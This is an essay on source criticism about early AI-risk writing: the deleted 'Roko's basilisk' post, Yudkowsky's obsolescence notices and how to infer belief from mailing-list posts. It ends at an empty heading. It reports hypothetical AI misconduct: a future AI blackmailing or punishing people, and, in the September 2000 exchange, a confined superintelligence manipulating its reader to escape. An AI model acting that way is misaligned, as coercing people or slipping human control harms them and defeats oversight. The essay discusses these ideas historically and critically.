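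On 23 July 2010 Roko, then a prolific contributor to LessWrong, published a post there titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He suggested that a future AI built to carry out humanity's considered wishes might punish people who had known about risks to human survival but had not given all they could to reduce them. The prospect of punishment would push people to give more now. He also thought that people who had considered this possibility were the most likely to be punished, so by his own argument the post put its readers at risk. The idea later became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical creature that kills with a glance.

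Other users mostly rejected the argument. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, they objected that once the AI existed, it would have no reason to waste resources punishing anyone for the past.

Yudkowsky replied angrily, calling Roko an idiot and telling readers, in capitals, not to think about such an AI in enough detail to give it a motive for blackmail. He said he was banning the post because it might cause "horrible nightmares". Roko had reported that one person at the Singularity Institute already had them. Yudkowsky also said the post might give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out their threats, although he doubted that anyone knew enough for this to happen.

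Yudkowsky then deleted the post and every comment under it. RationalWiki, which is hostile to LessWrong, has two articles that time the deletion slightly differently. According to *Roko's basilisk*, he deleted everything "within four hours", while *LessWrong* puts the deletion four hours after his reply. In a notice, he told users to stop discussing the subject. He wrote that the post had done psychological damage to some readers, and that this would justify removing it even if its claims were false, "which is hopefully the case". He ended with a command from his old mailing list: "As we used to say on SL4: KILLTHREAD."

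Roko left the site and, according to RationalWiki, deleted all his posts and comments. But RationalWiki cites his post of 22 July as a LessWrong page, so each item is worth checking before calling it lost. He returned briefly some months later, agreed that the post should not be public, and wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas."

The ban made the post more famous. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (December 2010), waitingforgodel promised a website that would record posts as LessWrong deleted them. Moderators occasionally removed mentions of the basilisk from old threads. RationalWiki complained that many of the removed comments argued against the basilisk, and its editors began receiving emails from worried readers who could not find those arguments on LessWrong.

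RationalWiki dates the end of the ban to October 2015, but its source shows only that the ban was over by then. The source is Bensinger (2015), *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, a LessWrong post announcing a new wiki page on the subject. Bensinger wrote that the ban "isn't in effect anymore" but did not say when it had ended.

### What Yudkowsky later said about his reasons

In 2014 Yudkowsky explained himself in Reddit comments, which the Alignment Forum page quotes at length. He wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He had never thought Roko's scenario was right, but he feared that some unknown variant of it might work. He saw no reason to keep such an idea on the site, since nobody could benefit from reading it. He was also indignant that Roko had published something Roko himself thought might harm people.

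His 2010 comment supports part of this. He wrote about superintelligences in general, and never claimed that the well-meaning AI in Roko's post would torture anybody. He also wrote that he was not sure he knew enough to be at risk himself. But he told readers that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive" to do great evil, which is a stronger warning than a routine precaution would call for. He seems to have thought the danger unlikely but real enough to act on.

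In 2010 the nightmares were the first reason he gave for the deletion, and he thought the harm to readers sufficient on its own. The 2014 passages on the wiki page do not mention them, and in one he writes that "nobody has actually been bitten by it", though he may have meant only that no AI had punished anyone. A historian who relied on the later comments would miss the most ordinary reason for the deletion. What he wrote at the time should be the first source for his motives in July 2010. He wrote the Reddit comments to defend himself after four years of mockery, and they are most useful where the earlier text is ambiguous.

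After the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in November 2014, moderators of a Reddit forum about the comic removed Yudkowsky's response and most of the replies. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong user directed readers to Yudkowsky's Reddit profile and to a saved copy on a text-sharing site. The moderators later restored the main comment. A reader who saw the thread while the comment was missing might have thought that Yudkowsky had withdrawn it.

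### How the hostile and friendly accounts differ

RationalWiki and Bensinger agree on most of the events. They disagree about what Roko was trying to do and how many people believed him.

RationalWiki presents the basilisk as an argument for accepting certain ideas about AI or giving money to develop it. Bensinger, who edited MIRI's book of the Sequences, replies that Roko wanted the opposite. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Institute's gates, Roko answered that he was "on the side of the mob". He wanted the Institute to change its plans so that no AI could use such threats.

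Bensinger is right about Roko's conclusion, but the exchange he quotes comes from the comments, and someone who read only the post could miss Roko's opposition to the AI. The post offered worried donors a way out. They could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving away any winnings, on the theory that some version of them in a parallel world would win. This is the "trick" in the title. RationalWiki explains it, but the friendlier accounts by Bensinger and LessWrong's wiki leave it out, so someone who read only those would not know that Roko had proposed a scheme for living with the AI.

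Bensinger argues that outsiders inferred from the ban that LessWrong users believed Roko's argument, and that they never cited anyone who had used it to raise money. RationalWiki has some evidence of distress, including the emails to its editors and a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community. In the survey, 331 of 1,606 people, about a fifth, reported some anxiety about the basilisk, but more than half of those 331 chose the answer that they worry about everything. The respondents also selected themselves, and a person can feel anxious about an idea without believing it. The evidence fits a small number of people in real distress much better than a community that accepted Roko's argument.

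Because the ban kept LessWrong users from discussing the matter on their own site, the hostile account circulated for a long time before they could respond there. An outside blogger, writing ten years after the post in *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), described the basilisk as mostly a meme for mocking LessWrong and still found it unclear how seriously anyone had taken it.

A short quotation can also prolong the dispute. A March 2026 mirror of Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky as calling the idea "a genuinely dangerous thought", a reading he objected to. His sentence was "You have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought", and he then lamented that people could be clever enough to do that and still fail to keep quiet. The phrase does seem to refer to Roko's post, but a fair quotation would include the whole sentence and his doubt that anyone knew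 enough to be in danger.

### Finding and grading the copies

Roko's post was online for only a few hours, yet several copies exist. RationalWiki links to a saved copy of the post and its comments, along with screenshots of Yudkowsky's reply and his removal notice. A commenter on Bensinger's post recommended another copy, hosted on Neocities, because it correctly showed who was answering whom. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a recent hostile retelling, refers readers to the Internet Archive. A capture there could be of the LessWrong page or of somebody's copy, so it is worth checking which.

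A less famous post may survive deletion in an email notification or in a feed reader, a program that downloads new posts from sites its user follows. GreaterWrong draws on LessWrong's data and may lose a post when LessWrong does, but both sites' addresses are worth searching in web archives, which may have captured their pages at different times. Bulk copies of a forum may also include the deleted post.

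Replies often preserve passages from a removed post, but later readers can mistake the quoted words for the replier's own. Yudkowsky opened his 2010 reply to Roko by quoting Roko on the nightmares at the Institute. Five years later, a LessWrong user quoted that passage as evidence of what Yudkowsky believed, and another user explained that the words were Roko's.

Researchers can grade a copy by checking whether it has the whole text, including the discussion, whether it was made before the quarrel began, and whether the person who made it had a stake in the quarrel.

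| Copy of Roko's post | How complete | When made | Who kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RationalWiki's saved copy | Post and comments | Probably just before the removal | Critics of LessWrong |
| Neocities copy | Post and comments, in threads | Unknown | Unknown |
| Extracts on LessWrong's wiki | A few sentences | By October 2015 | The site that removed it |
| Quotation in Yudkowsky's reply | One short passage | Before the removal | Roko's opponent |

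RationalWiki cites its saved copy for Yudkowsky's first reply as well as for the post, so somebody probably saved the page after the quarrel had started, between that reply and the deletion. Yudkowsky's notice leaves another small uncertainty because it refers to "the original version of this post". He may have meant the text he had taken down, but Roko could also have revised the post before then.

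The copy is probably reliable despite where it is kept. LessWrong's wiki page linked to it, and the site's defenders would have had good reason to complain if critics had altered the text.

Comparing the extracts that LessWrong's wiki and RationalWiki printed from Roko's post also helps. Both include the sentence about punishing donors who gave less than "100% of their disposable incomes", in identical words. LessWrong's wiki continues with two sentences on how the threat would encourage donations and why an AI with humanity's values might make it. RationalWiki replaces those with an ellipsis and continues with a passage on a "living hell" for many of the people trying to reduce the risk. Neither changed Roko's wording, but each kept the part that suited its account. Both also print Yudkowsky's reply with the same missing space, in "toACTUALLY", so they may have used the same copy.

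A citation should label the text as a copy, for example "copy of the deleted post, kept by RationalWiki". A historian can fairly mention that Roko came to regret the post, but need not guess who had the nightmares.

### Why the surviving deleted posts are a poor sample

People saved Roko's post because Yudkowsky reacted to it so vehemently in public. The rest of what Roko deleted, thousands of posts and comments according to RationalWiki, attracted far less attention. So even among one author's texts, survival depends heavily on whether a text caused a dispute.

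Generalizing from famous deletions is risky. The deleted LessWrong posts that are still readable include a good deal of drama, and might suggest that moderators mainly suppressed disturbing ideas. The ten entries from the 2024 log suggest more ordinary reasons, at least for the three that are explained: one was a duplicate, and two were deleted because their authors had second thoughts. But the other seven have no stated reason, and ten deletions from one summary are weak evidence about 2010.

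The same bias affects the common claim that censorship on the internet always backfires. A commenter under Bensinger's post pointed out that nobody hears about the cases where it works, and described a bot that removed every post about Tesla from a large Reddit forum for over a year before anyone noticed. Another user objected that such cases might be rare. Neither had figures, and these can't be worked out from the surviving copies, because nobody had a reason to save posts whose removal went unnoticed.

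A better sample would start from a list made before the deletions, such as an old snapshot of a forum's index or a subscriber's feed. Checking which of those posts still open would show how often posts disappear, including obscure ones. Researchers would still need the moderation log or the authors to establish who removed the missing posts.

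## Reading an author's notice that old writings are obsolete

An author can leave old writings online and add an *obsolescence notice*, a statement that those writings no longer represent the author's views. Yudkowsky did this with much of his early work, sometimes in a line at the top of one page and sometimes in a sentence that disowns several years of writing. A notice is evidence of what the author believed when writing it, and it does not erase the evidence of earlier beliefs.

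### Four notices and their cut-off dates

On his homepage in July 2026, Yudkowsky told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" who happened to have the same name. He added, "I do not share his opinions." A LessWrong user called Tiiba quoted an earlier version of the homepage that was harsher and less certain. In it, Yudkowsky called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete" and 2002-2003 "an iffy call".

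On a page about AI on the same website, Yudkowsky called "everything dated 2002 or earlier" completely obsolete. Muehlhauser gave an even later cutoff when he posted his timeline of Yudkowsky's publications, writing that, to his knowledge, everything on AI from before 2006 was obsolete.

| Notice | What it covers | When its author wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Homepage, older wording | 2001 and earlier; 2002–2003 uncertain | After 2003 |
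| Homepage, recent wording | 2001 and earlier | Unknown; still there in July 2026 |
| Page about AI | 2002 and earlier | Unknown |
| Muehlhauser's timeline | Writing on AI before 2006 | About 2011 |

The page about AI is hard to date because Yudkowsky wrote or edited it at different times. He mentions a book "now supposed to come out in late 2006", yet he also uses the name MIRI, which dates from 2013. The "now" in "I now consider completely obsolete" could refer to 2006, 2013 or some other year.

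Muehlhauser's remark is weaker evidence because he hedged it and was reporting someone else's views. He also gave a different reason, "the nature of a quickly-moving field", which could apply to a paper that its author still thought sensible. His cut-off covers *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, from 2004, which Yudkowsky listed on his own page under "Older Essays" without calling it obsolete.

The status of work from 2002 is unclear. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether very intelligent beings would eventually get bored. The essay is dated 25 January 2002, which makes it obsolete according to the page about AI but not according to the homepage cut-off. On the page about AI, however, he also recommends an essay on fun, in words that closely match the opening of *Singularity Fun Theory*, and does not list it among the older essays. He made another exception there for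 a book chapter from 2002. He no longer thought its theory useful for building an AI, but he still considered it "a decent hypothesis" about how human intelligence evolved. This specific comment is better evidence of his opinion of the chapter than the general statement above it.

One reader took the phrase "different person" literally. In the comments under Muehlhauser's timeline, a user asked why it left out a story from 1993, and another replied that a different person with the same name had written it. The first user retracted the question but cited the date, the author's middle name and a mention in Yudkowsky's later writing as evidence that the story was his. The second user then admitted to having read "his attempt to distance himself from his youthful indiscretions overly literally". The first user had been right, but the comment stayed retracted because LessWrong had no way to undo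 a retraction.

### What authors withdraw when they call a text obsolete

The 1993 story probably contained no opinion for Yudkowsky to withdraw. He was 13 or 14 that year, and his notice was mainly a warning to readers not to judge him as an adult by the style he wrote in as a teenager.

Other notices concern a particular version of a text. At the top of *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky wrote that a later series of posts on LessWrong had "obsoleted" it. A programmer might label old software the same way, and the label does not imply that Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the main idea. The notice links to LessWrong, so it dates from 2009 or later.

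He sometimes dropped a word but kept the idea. On the page about AI, he explained that "Singularity" once had a narrower meaning and had since picked up "unsavory connotations". He told readers to "forget the word", then immediately described an AI that rewrites itself and becomes far more capable than people. A historian who searched his later work for "singularity" and found little would be wrong to conclude that he had abandoned the idea.

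Yudkowsky included such a notice in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) before the text had gone out of date. The essay proposes that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He described it as current as of May 2004 and joked that it should last until late June, "when I plan to have an unexpected insight". A later bracketed note says that it took two days, but that the text "isn't too far from the mark". He changed something almost at once and left the essay largely as it was, so a quotation from it needs the month as well as the year.

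*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* is a harder case. In it, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined that a later researcher might write *Creating Friendlier AI*, with "an utterly different underlying philosophy". He thought a truly perfect Friendly AI would be smart enough to redesign itself along the new lines. He plainly expected that somebody might improve on his work, but he did not disown it there. MIRI later reissued the text under its own new name with no warning in the opening pages. Someone who starts with that copy would not know that Yudkowsky disowns everything from 2001 on his homepage.

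Readers disagreed about how much of CFAI was still useful. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a LessWrong discussion from about 2011, one user wrote that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* had largely replaced it. Another knew people at the Institute who thought it made important points found nowhere else. A different LessWrong user judged it part by part, from memory: the chapters on why an AI would not think like a human were still relevant, the design was mostly premature speculation, and the policy chapter was mostly wrong. A reader who relies on a blanket cut-off date would miss these distinctions.

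Another user in the 2011 discussion called the notices "brand control". This user claimed, as an example, that *The Singularitarian Principles* had a large warning "for just a few sentences" that supported "the Singularity" and not specifically a friendly one. Yudkowsky may well have cared about the Institute's reputation, but the example is poor because those few sentences contain the goal. His views changed most on whether any superintelligence would do, or only a friendly one.

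### What Yudkowsky withdrew from "The Plan to Singularity"

"The Plan to Singularity" shows how much an author's notice of obsolescence can leave unaffected. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky first told the Singularitarian list about it on 17 September 1999, when he was calling it "Creating the Singularity". He announced the finished version to the Extropians on 1 January 2000. In that message, Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, proposed to start an AI industry by developing open-source AI, whose code anyone could use and improve. The industry's work would lead to a "seed AI", which could improve itself until it was more intelligent than people. "Assuming we get started soon," he wrote, "the target date is 2010."

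He marked large parts of the plan obsolete on 1 September 2000, five weeks after the Singularity Institute's founding. In the note at the top, Yudkowsky withdrew four things, with varying firmness:

- The AI industry, which "may turn out be unnecessary".
- Open-source development, which the Institute "does not currently plan" to use.
- The technological timeline, which he had shortened to three stages of work by a private team.
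- Most of the advice on setting up an institute, because he had now set one up.

He wrote this because he understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had supposed. If it proved harder, the old strategies would still be "a valid fallback plan". So in 2000 he used "obsolete" because he had become more hopeful about building a self-improving AI quickly. Nothing in the note suggests that he had begun to worry about what such an AI might do.

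The note does not mention safety, though it is easy to read that worry back into it. One version of *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* only quotes the author's reasons, the founding of the Institute and a shift in AI strategy. Another version adds that talk of the Singularity was giving way to a more precise approach to "developing safe, self-improving AI".

The note leaves out much of the plan. Yudkowsky still held that nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that people needed to create a superhuman AI first. He wrote, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity. He also wanted supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed.

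He later took nearly the opposite position on regulation. By 2023 he was publicly calling for a halt to advanced AI development, and LessWrong lists an April 2026 post of his titled "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction". The passage on evading regulation is therefore good evidence only of his views in 2000. Historians can't use the September 2000 note to date the change, though, because he didn't revise that passage.

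The 2010 date also needs careful reading. In the plan, Yudkowsky explained that it was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies. He separately estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace and nobody intervened. He gave 2020 for AI and a 50% chance by 2012 for nanotechnology, adding that recent breakthroughs might bring the nanotechnology date forward to 2010 or earlier. Anyone testing his early forecasts, as people have in disputes such as *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, should use these estimates and not the 2010 target.

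### Checking the 2008 account against earlier texts

Yudkowsky's 2008 posts about his earlier mistakes, known to readers as his "coming of age" series, explain much more than the notices do. When the LessWrong user Tiiba asked which ideas Yudkowsky had abandoned, another user answered by summarizing one of these posts, "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth".

According to this summary, the young Yudkowsky reasoned that he should build a superintelligent AI whether or not moral value is real. If it is real, the AI would probably discover it and do what is right. If it isn't, a world in which the AI kills everyone would be no worse than the present one.

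He later saw that the first step fails. If a superintelligence that tries to maximize value were changed only so that it tried to minimize value, it would be just as intelligent. Intelligence alone therefore can't guarantee good behavior, and somebody has to give the AI the right goals.

"The Plan to Singularity" supports part of this account. Yudkowsky expected the seed AI to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", and he doubted that it mattered whether a mature mind had started out as a human baby or an AI. But he also wanted to move quickly because he expected nanotechnology to lead to a war that might kill everyone, and he hoped a superhuman AI would prevent it. He counted "widespread war and billions of deaths" as at least a partial failure. Someone who knew only the summary might think he had been indifferent to human extinction, when avoiding it was the plan's most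 urgent aim.

The summary also makes the change sound sudden, describing an "epiphany" in the early 2000s, when he supposedly coined the term "Friendly AI". The texts suggest a slower change. In *Creating Friendly AI*, from 2001, he already wrote that a failure could do unlimited harm and that the future of humanity was at stake. Yet in *Singularity Fun Theory*, seven months later, he allowed that "objective morality" might exist and might make his whole discussion of fun irrelevant. He had apparently started to work on the danger before he had fully given up the old idea. One conditional sentence is thin evidence, but it fits the MIRI timeline, which spreads the change over 2000 to 2003. A gradual change may also explain why he found 2002 and 2003 hard to classify.

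Yudkowsky's 2008 posts are probably reliable on the main point, that he once trusted a superintelligence to find the right morality for itself. He had little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake, and admitting it could damage his credibility. Under one of the posts, a reader asked how much his "gross past failures" had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. The posts are less reliable on dates and the order of events, because he was using his own life to teach lessons about reasoning, and a lesson is easier to follow with a clear turning point.

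### Other writers who changed their minds

Scott Alexander keeps a numbered list called *Mistakes* on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, of cases where he got a major part of a post wrong. In an October 2022 entry, he withdraws his claim to have won a bet about AI progress. For a historian, the list is much more useful than a cut-off year because each entry identifies the post and the error. But he leaves out failed predictions and minor mistakes, so a post's absence from the list doesn't show that he still agrees with all of it.

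Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012 and later wrote that he had come to take the risks of AI more seriously. Open Philanthropy, a funder he helped start, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017, according to the MIRI timeline. The grants show that the funder had come to think MIRI worth supporting, but not which of his 2012 objections Karnofsky had dropped. To find that out, a reader has to compare the critique with his later writing.

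In December 2025, Yudkowsky invited people to contradict his account of what Open Philanthropy used to believe about AI. In the discussion, he ruled out opinions expressed after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. He argued that ChatGPT had changed which views were respectable, so later statements were not evidence of what people had thought before. The same caution applies to his own notices, since he wrote them later than the work they describe.

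### Quoting a text that its author has disowned

Readers often arrive at an old page through a direct link and never see a warning on the author's homepage. In *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, jefftk (2017) described a machine learning researcher who dismissed Yudkowsky as a crank because of an old page called "So you want to be a seed AI programmer", and who therefore thought little of everything associated with him, including effective altruism. A writer who quotes such a page should mention any notice that covers it, even if the notice is on another page.

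The date belongs in the sentence itself. "Yudkowsky argued in January 2000 that supporters should be ready to evade regulation of AI, a position he later abandoned" is accurate and fair. The present tense, "Yudkowsky argues", would be false, and leaving the passage out because he has disowned it would hide how much his views changed.

He may still hold some of the ideas in a text he has disowned. The plan depended on an AI that could redesign itself and become more intelligent each time. On the page where he calls everything from 2002 or earlier obsolete, he still describes that kind of AI as the subject of his work.

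## Inferring what writers believed from informal posts

People often wrote list messages in minutes, in reply to someone else. A reader who concludes from such a message that "Yudkowsky believed this in 1998", or that "early writers on AI safety believed this", is making several assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

| Assumption | What can break it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The author posted these words | Misread quotation marks, a clipped sentence, guessed authorship | The full message |
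| The author meant them as an assertion | A joke, devil's advocacy, a hypothetical voice | The rest of the thread |
| The author believed them | A particular audience, haste, the heat of a quarrel | The same claim made elsewhere, and actions that fit it |
| The belief lasted | A change of mind | Later dated messages |
| Other people shared it | Silence, moderation, dissent in another thread | Those people's own messages |

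If each of five assumptions has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is only 59%.

Even people who know an author can get authorship wrong. In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, one person wrote that a survey "suggests" Yudkowsky had put the risk from AI at 96–98% a year earlier. The survey was anonymous, and the commenter had matched a response to Yudkowsky by its style. The person who ran the survey replied that he didn't know who had written it.

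Readers also disagree about whether a post is a joke, even when they read it soon after publication and can still ask its author. Yudkowsky published his essay on facing likely extinction "with dignity" on 1 April 2022. Among those who commented within months of publication, one reader had been convinced that it was an April Fool's joke, and another linked to a comment to show that it was serious.

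Some statements fall between joke and assertion. In a letter published in March 2000 in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programming magazine, Yudkowsky wrote that he and others had "half-seriously speculated" that progress would go to infinity once AIs did the research. He illustrated this with the same series of shrinking doubling times that Papworth copied from his website in 2005, so he was using the series by 2000. But his November 1996 message on nanotechnology used the same reasoning to predict the Singularity in about 2025, with no sign that he was half joking. He may have been less serious in 1996 than he sounded, or he may have played down an old argument for an audience of programmers. Each text is better evidence than the other of how he wanted to present the idea when he wrote it.

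"Believed" can mean two things, because some people report what their own reasoning implies and others adjust for the chance that people who disagree with them are right. Commenters on the 2022 post had heard that Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%. One of them thought that this figure excluded "miracles", meaning cases in which he had been too pessimistic, and guessed that his overall estimate was around 95%. The two figures give humanity a one in 10,000 and a one in 20 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

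### What historians of ideas say about intention

Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, wrote the best-known essay on this problem, *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969). He argued that a reader who knows what a sentence means may still not understand it without knowing what the author was doing in writing it. Suppose a Renaissance book advises princes to learn how not to be virtuous. Its author was repeating a commonplace if many books of the time gave that advice, and attacking one if hardly any did. The wording is the same either way, so the reader has to look at what other people were writing.

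Skinner also criticized two common habits of historians that are especially tempting with old mailing lists. One is to combine an author's scattered remarks into a doctrine the author never put forward. The other is to describe a text in terms of what came later, as if the author had been aiming at it.

In *The Errors of Linguistic Contextualism*, Mark Bevir (1992) accepted that a text's meaning comes from its author's intentions but denied that there is any fixed method for recovering them. Authors can depart from the conventions of their time, so knowing those conventions helps but doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. Bevir judged interpretations by whether the evidence supports them.

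Both arguments are useful for mailing lists. Skinner's question is easier to answer for a post than for most books, because a post is usually a reply and the archive often has the message it replies to. Bevir's caution applies because people on the lists made up their own terms. In the 1998 message below, for example, Yudkowsky calls one route to superintelligence a "Slow Horizon". Readers can work out what he meant from the rest of his sentence, but not from a survey of how Extropians generally used words.

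### Yudkowsky on AI and the Singularity, September 1998

On 12 September 1998, during the debate Hanson organized on Vinge's ideas, Yudkowsky replied to a message from Hal Finney about Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, in which humanity disappears from the Earth. Finney thought the novel pointed to people merging into a group mind rather than to advanced AI, but he wrote that he didn't know whether Vinge proposed this seriously in his nonfiction.

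Yudkowsky agreed about the fiction and added examples from Vinge's other stories, but wrote, "In real life, I expect the Singularity to occur due to AI." He argued that making people more intelligent takes a two-stage cycle, in which better technology improves minds and those minds improve the technology. He thought this cycle would be slow, which was great for stories, and contrasted it with the "one-step" cycle of a pure AI.

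There is little reason to doubt that he meant this. The words "in real life" separate his own forecast from the discussion of novels, and he supported the forecast with an argument. He had also written guides to improving intelligence through neurosurgery, so he was playing down an approach he himself had worked on. He objected that its methods needed years of preparation and had to begin in infancy to be truly effective.

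Below his name is the disclaimer, "Unless otherwise specified, I'm not telling you everything I think I know." He used the same line in his 1999 announcement of the Singularitarian list, so it was probably a standard signature that he didn't write with Finney in mind. It means he may have left things out, but it doesn't cast doubt on what he wrote. For example, he gave no date for the Singularity in this message and did not mention any danger from AI, but this doesn't show that he had no opinion on either.

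The signature also contains better evidence: one of its two links is to a file called "AI_design.temp.html", which suggests that he was already trying to work out how to build such an AI. People sometimes work on projects they doubt, but less often than they make passing remarks they don't believe.

He had made a longer case for rapid progress by AI five days earlier, and he went on holding the belief. AI was still the route to the Singularity in the plan he announced in January 2000, and by the end of that year he was working for an institute set up to build an AI.

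It is much harder to show that others on the list agreed. In the same debate, More doubted that human-level AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people, and den Otter wanted to create superintelligence from humans. Three months later, Nick Bostrom disagreed with Yudkowsky on another question. According to a comment on the 2022 post, Yudkowsky had argued, on or shortly before 6 December, that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent and still have no motive to act morally.

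A historian can therefore write that in September 1998 Yudkowsky expected AI, not enhanced humans, to bring about the Singularity. The evidence does not support writing that "the Extropians expected" this or that "Yudkowsky was certain" of it. Calling the message an early warning about AI would be the second mistake Skinner described, because it reads Yudkowsky's later concerns into an earlier text.

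### A sharper exchange in September 2000

Two years later, members of the Extropians list were arguing about why an AI would want to be friendly. Michael Lorrey thought people could stop a superintelligence from gaining much power over the physical world. On 5 September Yudkowsky replied that it would have such power if "even one binary bit of information" escaped from the computer. His example was a line of text on a monitor in a locked and guarded laboratory. He thought the AI could use the text to manipulate whoever read it.

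Lorrey, addressing him as "Eli", objected that nobody gives a three-year-old the controls to nuclear bombs. Yudkowsky answered, "Mikey, we don't have a choice."

The nickname was a retort, and both men were annoyed enough to exaggerate. Yudkowsky probably did not mean "one binary bit" literally, because a line of text contains hundreds of bits. A safer inference is that he expected confinement to fail even if the AI could communicate very little. His remark about having no choice sounds like something said to win an argument, but it fits "The Plan to Singularity", where he had written in a calmer setting that people could not be picky. He therefore seems to have been giving a short version of an opinion he already held.

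The message also includes an easily misattributed claim, that "One gets it right the first time" when designing a friendly AI. Yudkowsky wrote this sentence, Lorrey quoted it, and Yudkowsky then quoted Lorrey's message, so two ">" marks come before it. A reader who missed the second mark would attribute the sentence to Lorrey, who was challenging it.

By 24 September Yudkowsky was openly frustrated that weeks of explanation had made no difference. When Samantha Atkins told him that a leader had to learn to motivate people, he described what he might say if, "hypothetically", he were "a pessimistic and cynical person". That person would say that talking to anyone outside a small group only made him more likely to "get lynched or shut down". Starting a quotation after "hypothetically" would make this look like a plain statement of his views. He may have half agreed with it, since he went on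 to say that learning to deal with people had become a lower priority for him. But he chose not to assert it, so a quotation should keep the hypothetical framing.

He also told Atkins that he no longer thought of building a self-improving AI as "the greatest project in human history", and now expected it to cost less than a typical large corporation had spent preparing its computers for the year 2000. Anyone quoting the earlier view should therefore date it to before September 2000.

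### Putting numbers on a post

Rough numbers can show how much a post should change a reader's view of what its writer believed. The numbers below are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured how often people on these lists posted things they didn't believe.

Suppose that before reading a post, a historian thinks there is a 0.3 probability that its author held a certain belief. The post asserts the belief, and the historian judges that the author was six times likelier to write it if he held the belief than if he didn't. The calculation has three steps:

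1. Turn the probability into odds: 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43.
2. Multiply by the ratio: 0.43 × 6 = 2.57.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability: 2.57 ÷ (1 + 2.57) = 0.72.

Now suppose the thread was a game in which people took up positions for fun. The author might well have written the post without believing it, so the ratio falls to 1.5. The odds become 0.64 and the probability 0.39, only slightly higher than before the historian read the post. If the historian can't tell whether the thread was a game, the probability lies between 0.39 and 0.72. Reading the rest of the thread to find out would help more than rereading the sentence.

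Four more posts like the first in the same thread add less evidence than they seem to. Whatever could have made the first post misleading, such as a joke or a quarrel, probably affected the others too, and people who take a side in an argument tend to go on defending it. The later posts are nearly as likely whether or not the writer believes them, so each should have a likelihood ratio much closer to 1. The historian could multiply by six for each of the five posts only if they were independent, in which case the probability would come to 0.9997.

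| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0.30 |
| One post in a playful thread | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| One post in an earnest thread | 6 | 0.72 |
| Five posts, with a ratio of 1.2 for each after the first | 12.4 | 0.84 |
| Five posts wrongly treated as independent | 7,776 | 0.9997 |

A post written in a different year for different readers adds stronger evidence of what a writer believed than a fifth post from the same week. Yudkowsky's plan of January 2000 therefore supports the 1998 message better than another reply to Finney would have.

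### The dispute over Ben Garfinkel's 2022 post

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, used some of Yudkowsky's early writings to judge his current reliability. Yudkowsky had recently written that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel gave six examples and argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on this more than to anyone else who was smart and had thought about AI risk for a long time.

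| Garfinkel's example | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and lead to extinction by default | Up to 1999 | Wrong on the date |
| Yudkowsky's team might build a more-than-human AI, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Wrong |
| A small team with little computing power could produce a sudden leap in AI | 2008 | Disputed |
| The early arguments for AI risk were close to decisive | By the early 2010s | A judgment about arguments |
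| "Coherence arguments", about why capable agents would pursue consistent goals, were strong | Mid-2010s | A judgment about arguments |
| Yudkowsky had not acknowledged his mixed record | 2022 | Disputed |

Garfinkel acknowledged some of the limits. He called the examples "cherry-picked", wrote that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better, and admitted that he hadn't fully read some of the works he described. He estimated about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something.

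He explained only afterwards how he had chosen the examples. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had come to think that each stage of Yudkowsky's career rested on a dramatic and overconfident belief. He wrote down the examples that came to mind first. When he realized he couldn't show they were representative, he dropped that claim and kept the examples.

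#### Problems with the old quotations

Commenters on Garfinkel's post found that he had left out a hedge when quoting the 2001 forecast. He quoted the range from 2005 to 2020, with 2008 or 2010 most likely, but not the next sentence, in which the forecast was "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". The forecast was still wrong, but the omission made it look more confident than it was.

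The nanotechnology passage exists in more than one version. Garfinkel dated it to 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that Yudkowsky had written most of the essay at 17, and quoted a differently worded version of the passage. Another commenter could not find the guess about 2010 in the linked copy or in an archived one, but found it in a third. The essay is probably "Staring into the Singularity", which Yudkowsky revised several times, so anyone using the guess as evidence needs to say which version it comes from.

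In the plan of January 2000, Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a 50% chance of arriving by 2012. This estimate was still much too early, but it is better evidence of what he believed than "no later than 2010", because it is less confident and appeared in a document meant to guide other people's decisions.

#### Cherry-picking and Garfinkel's reply

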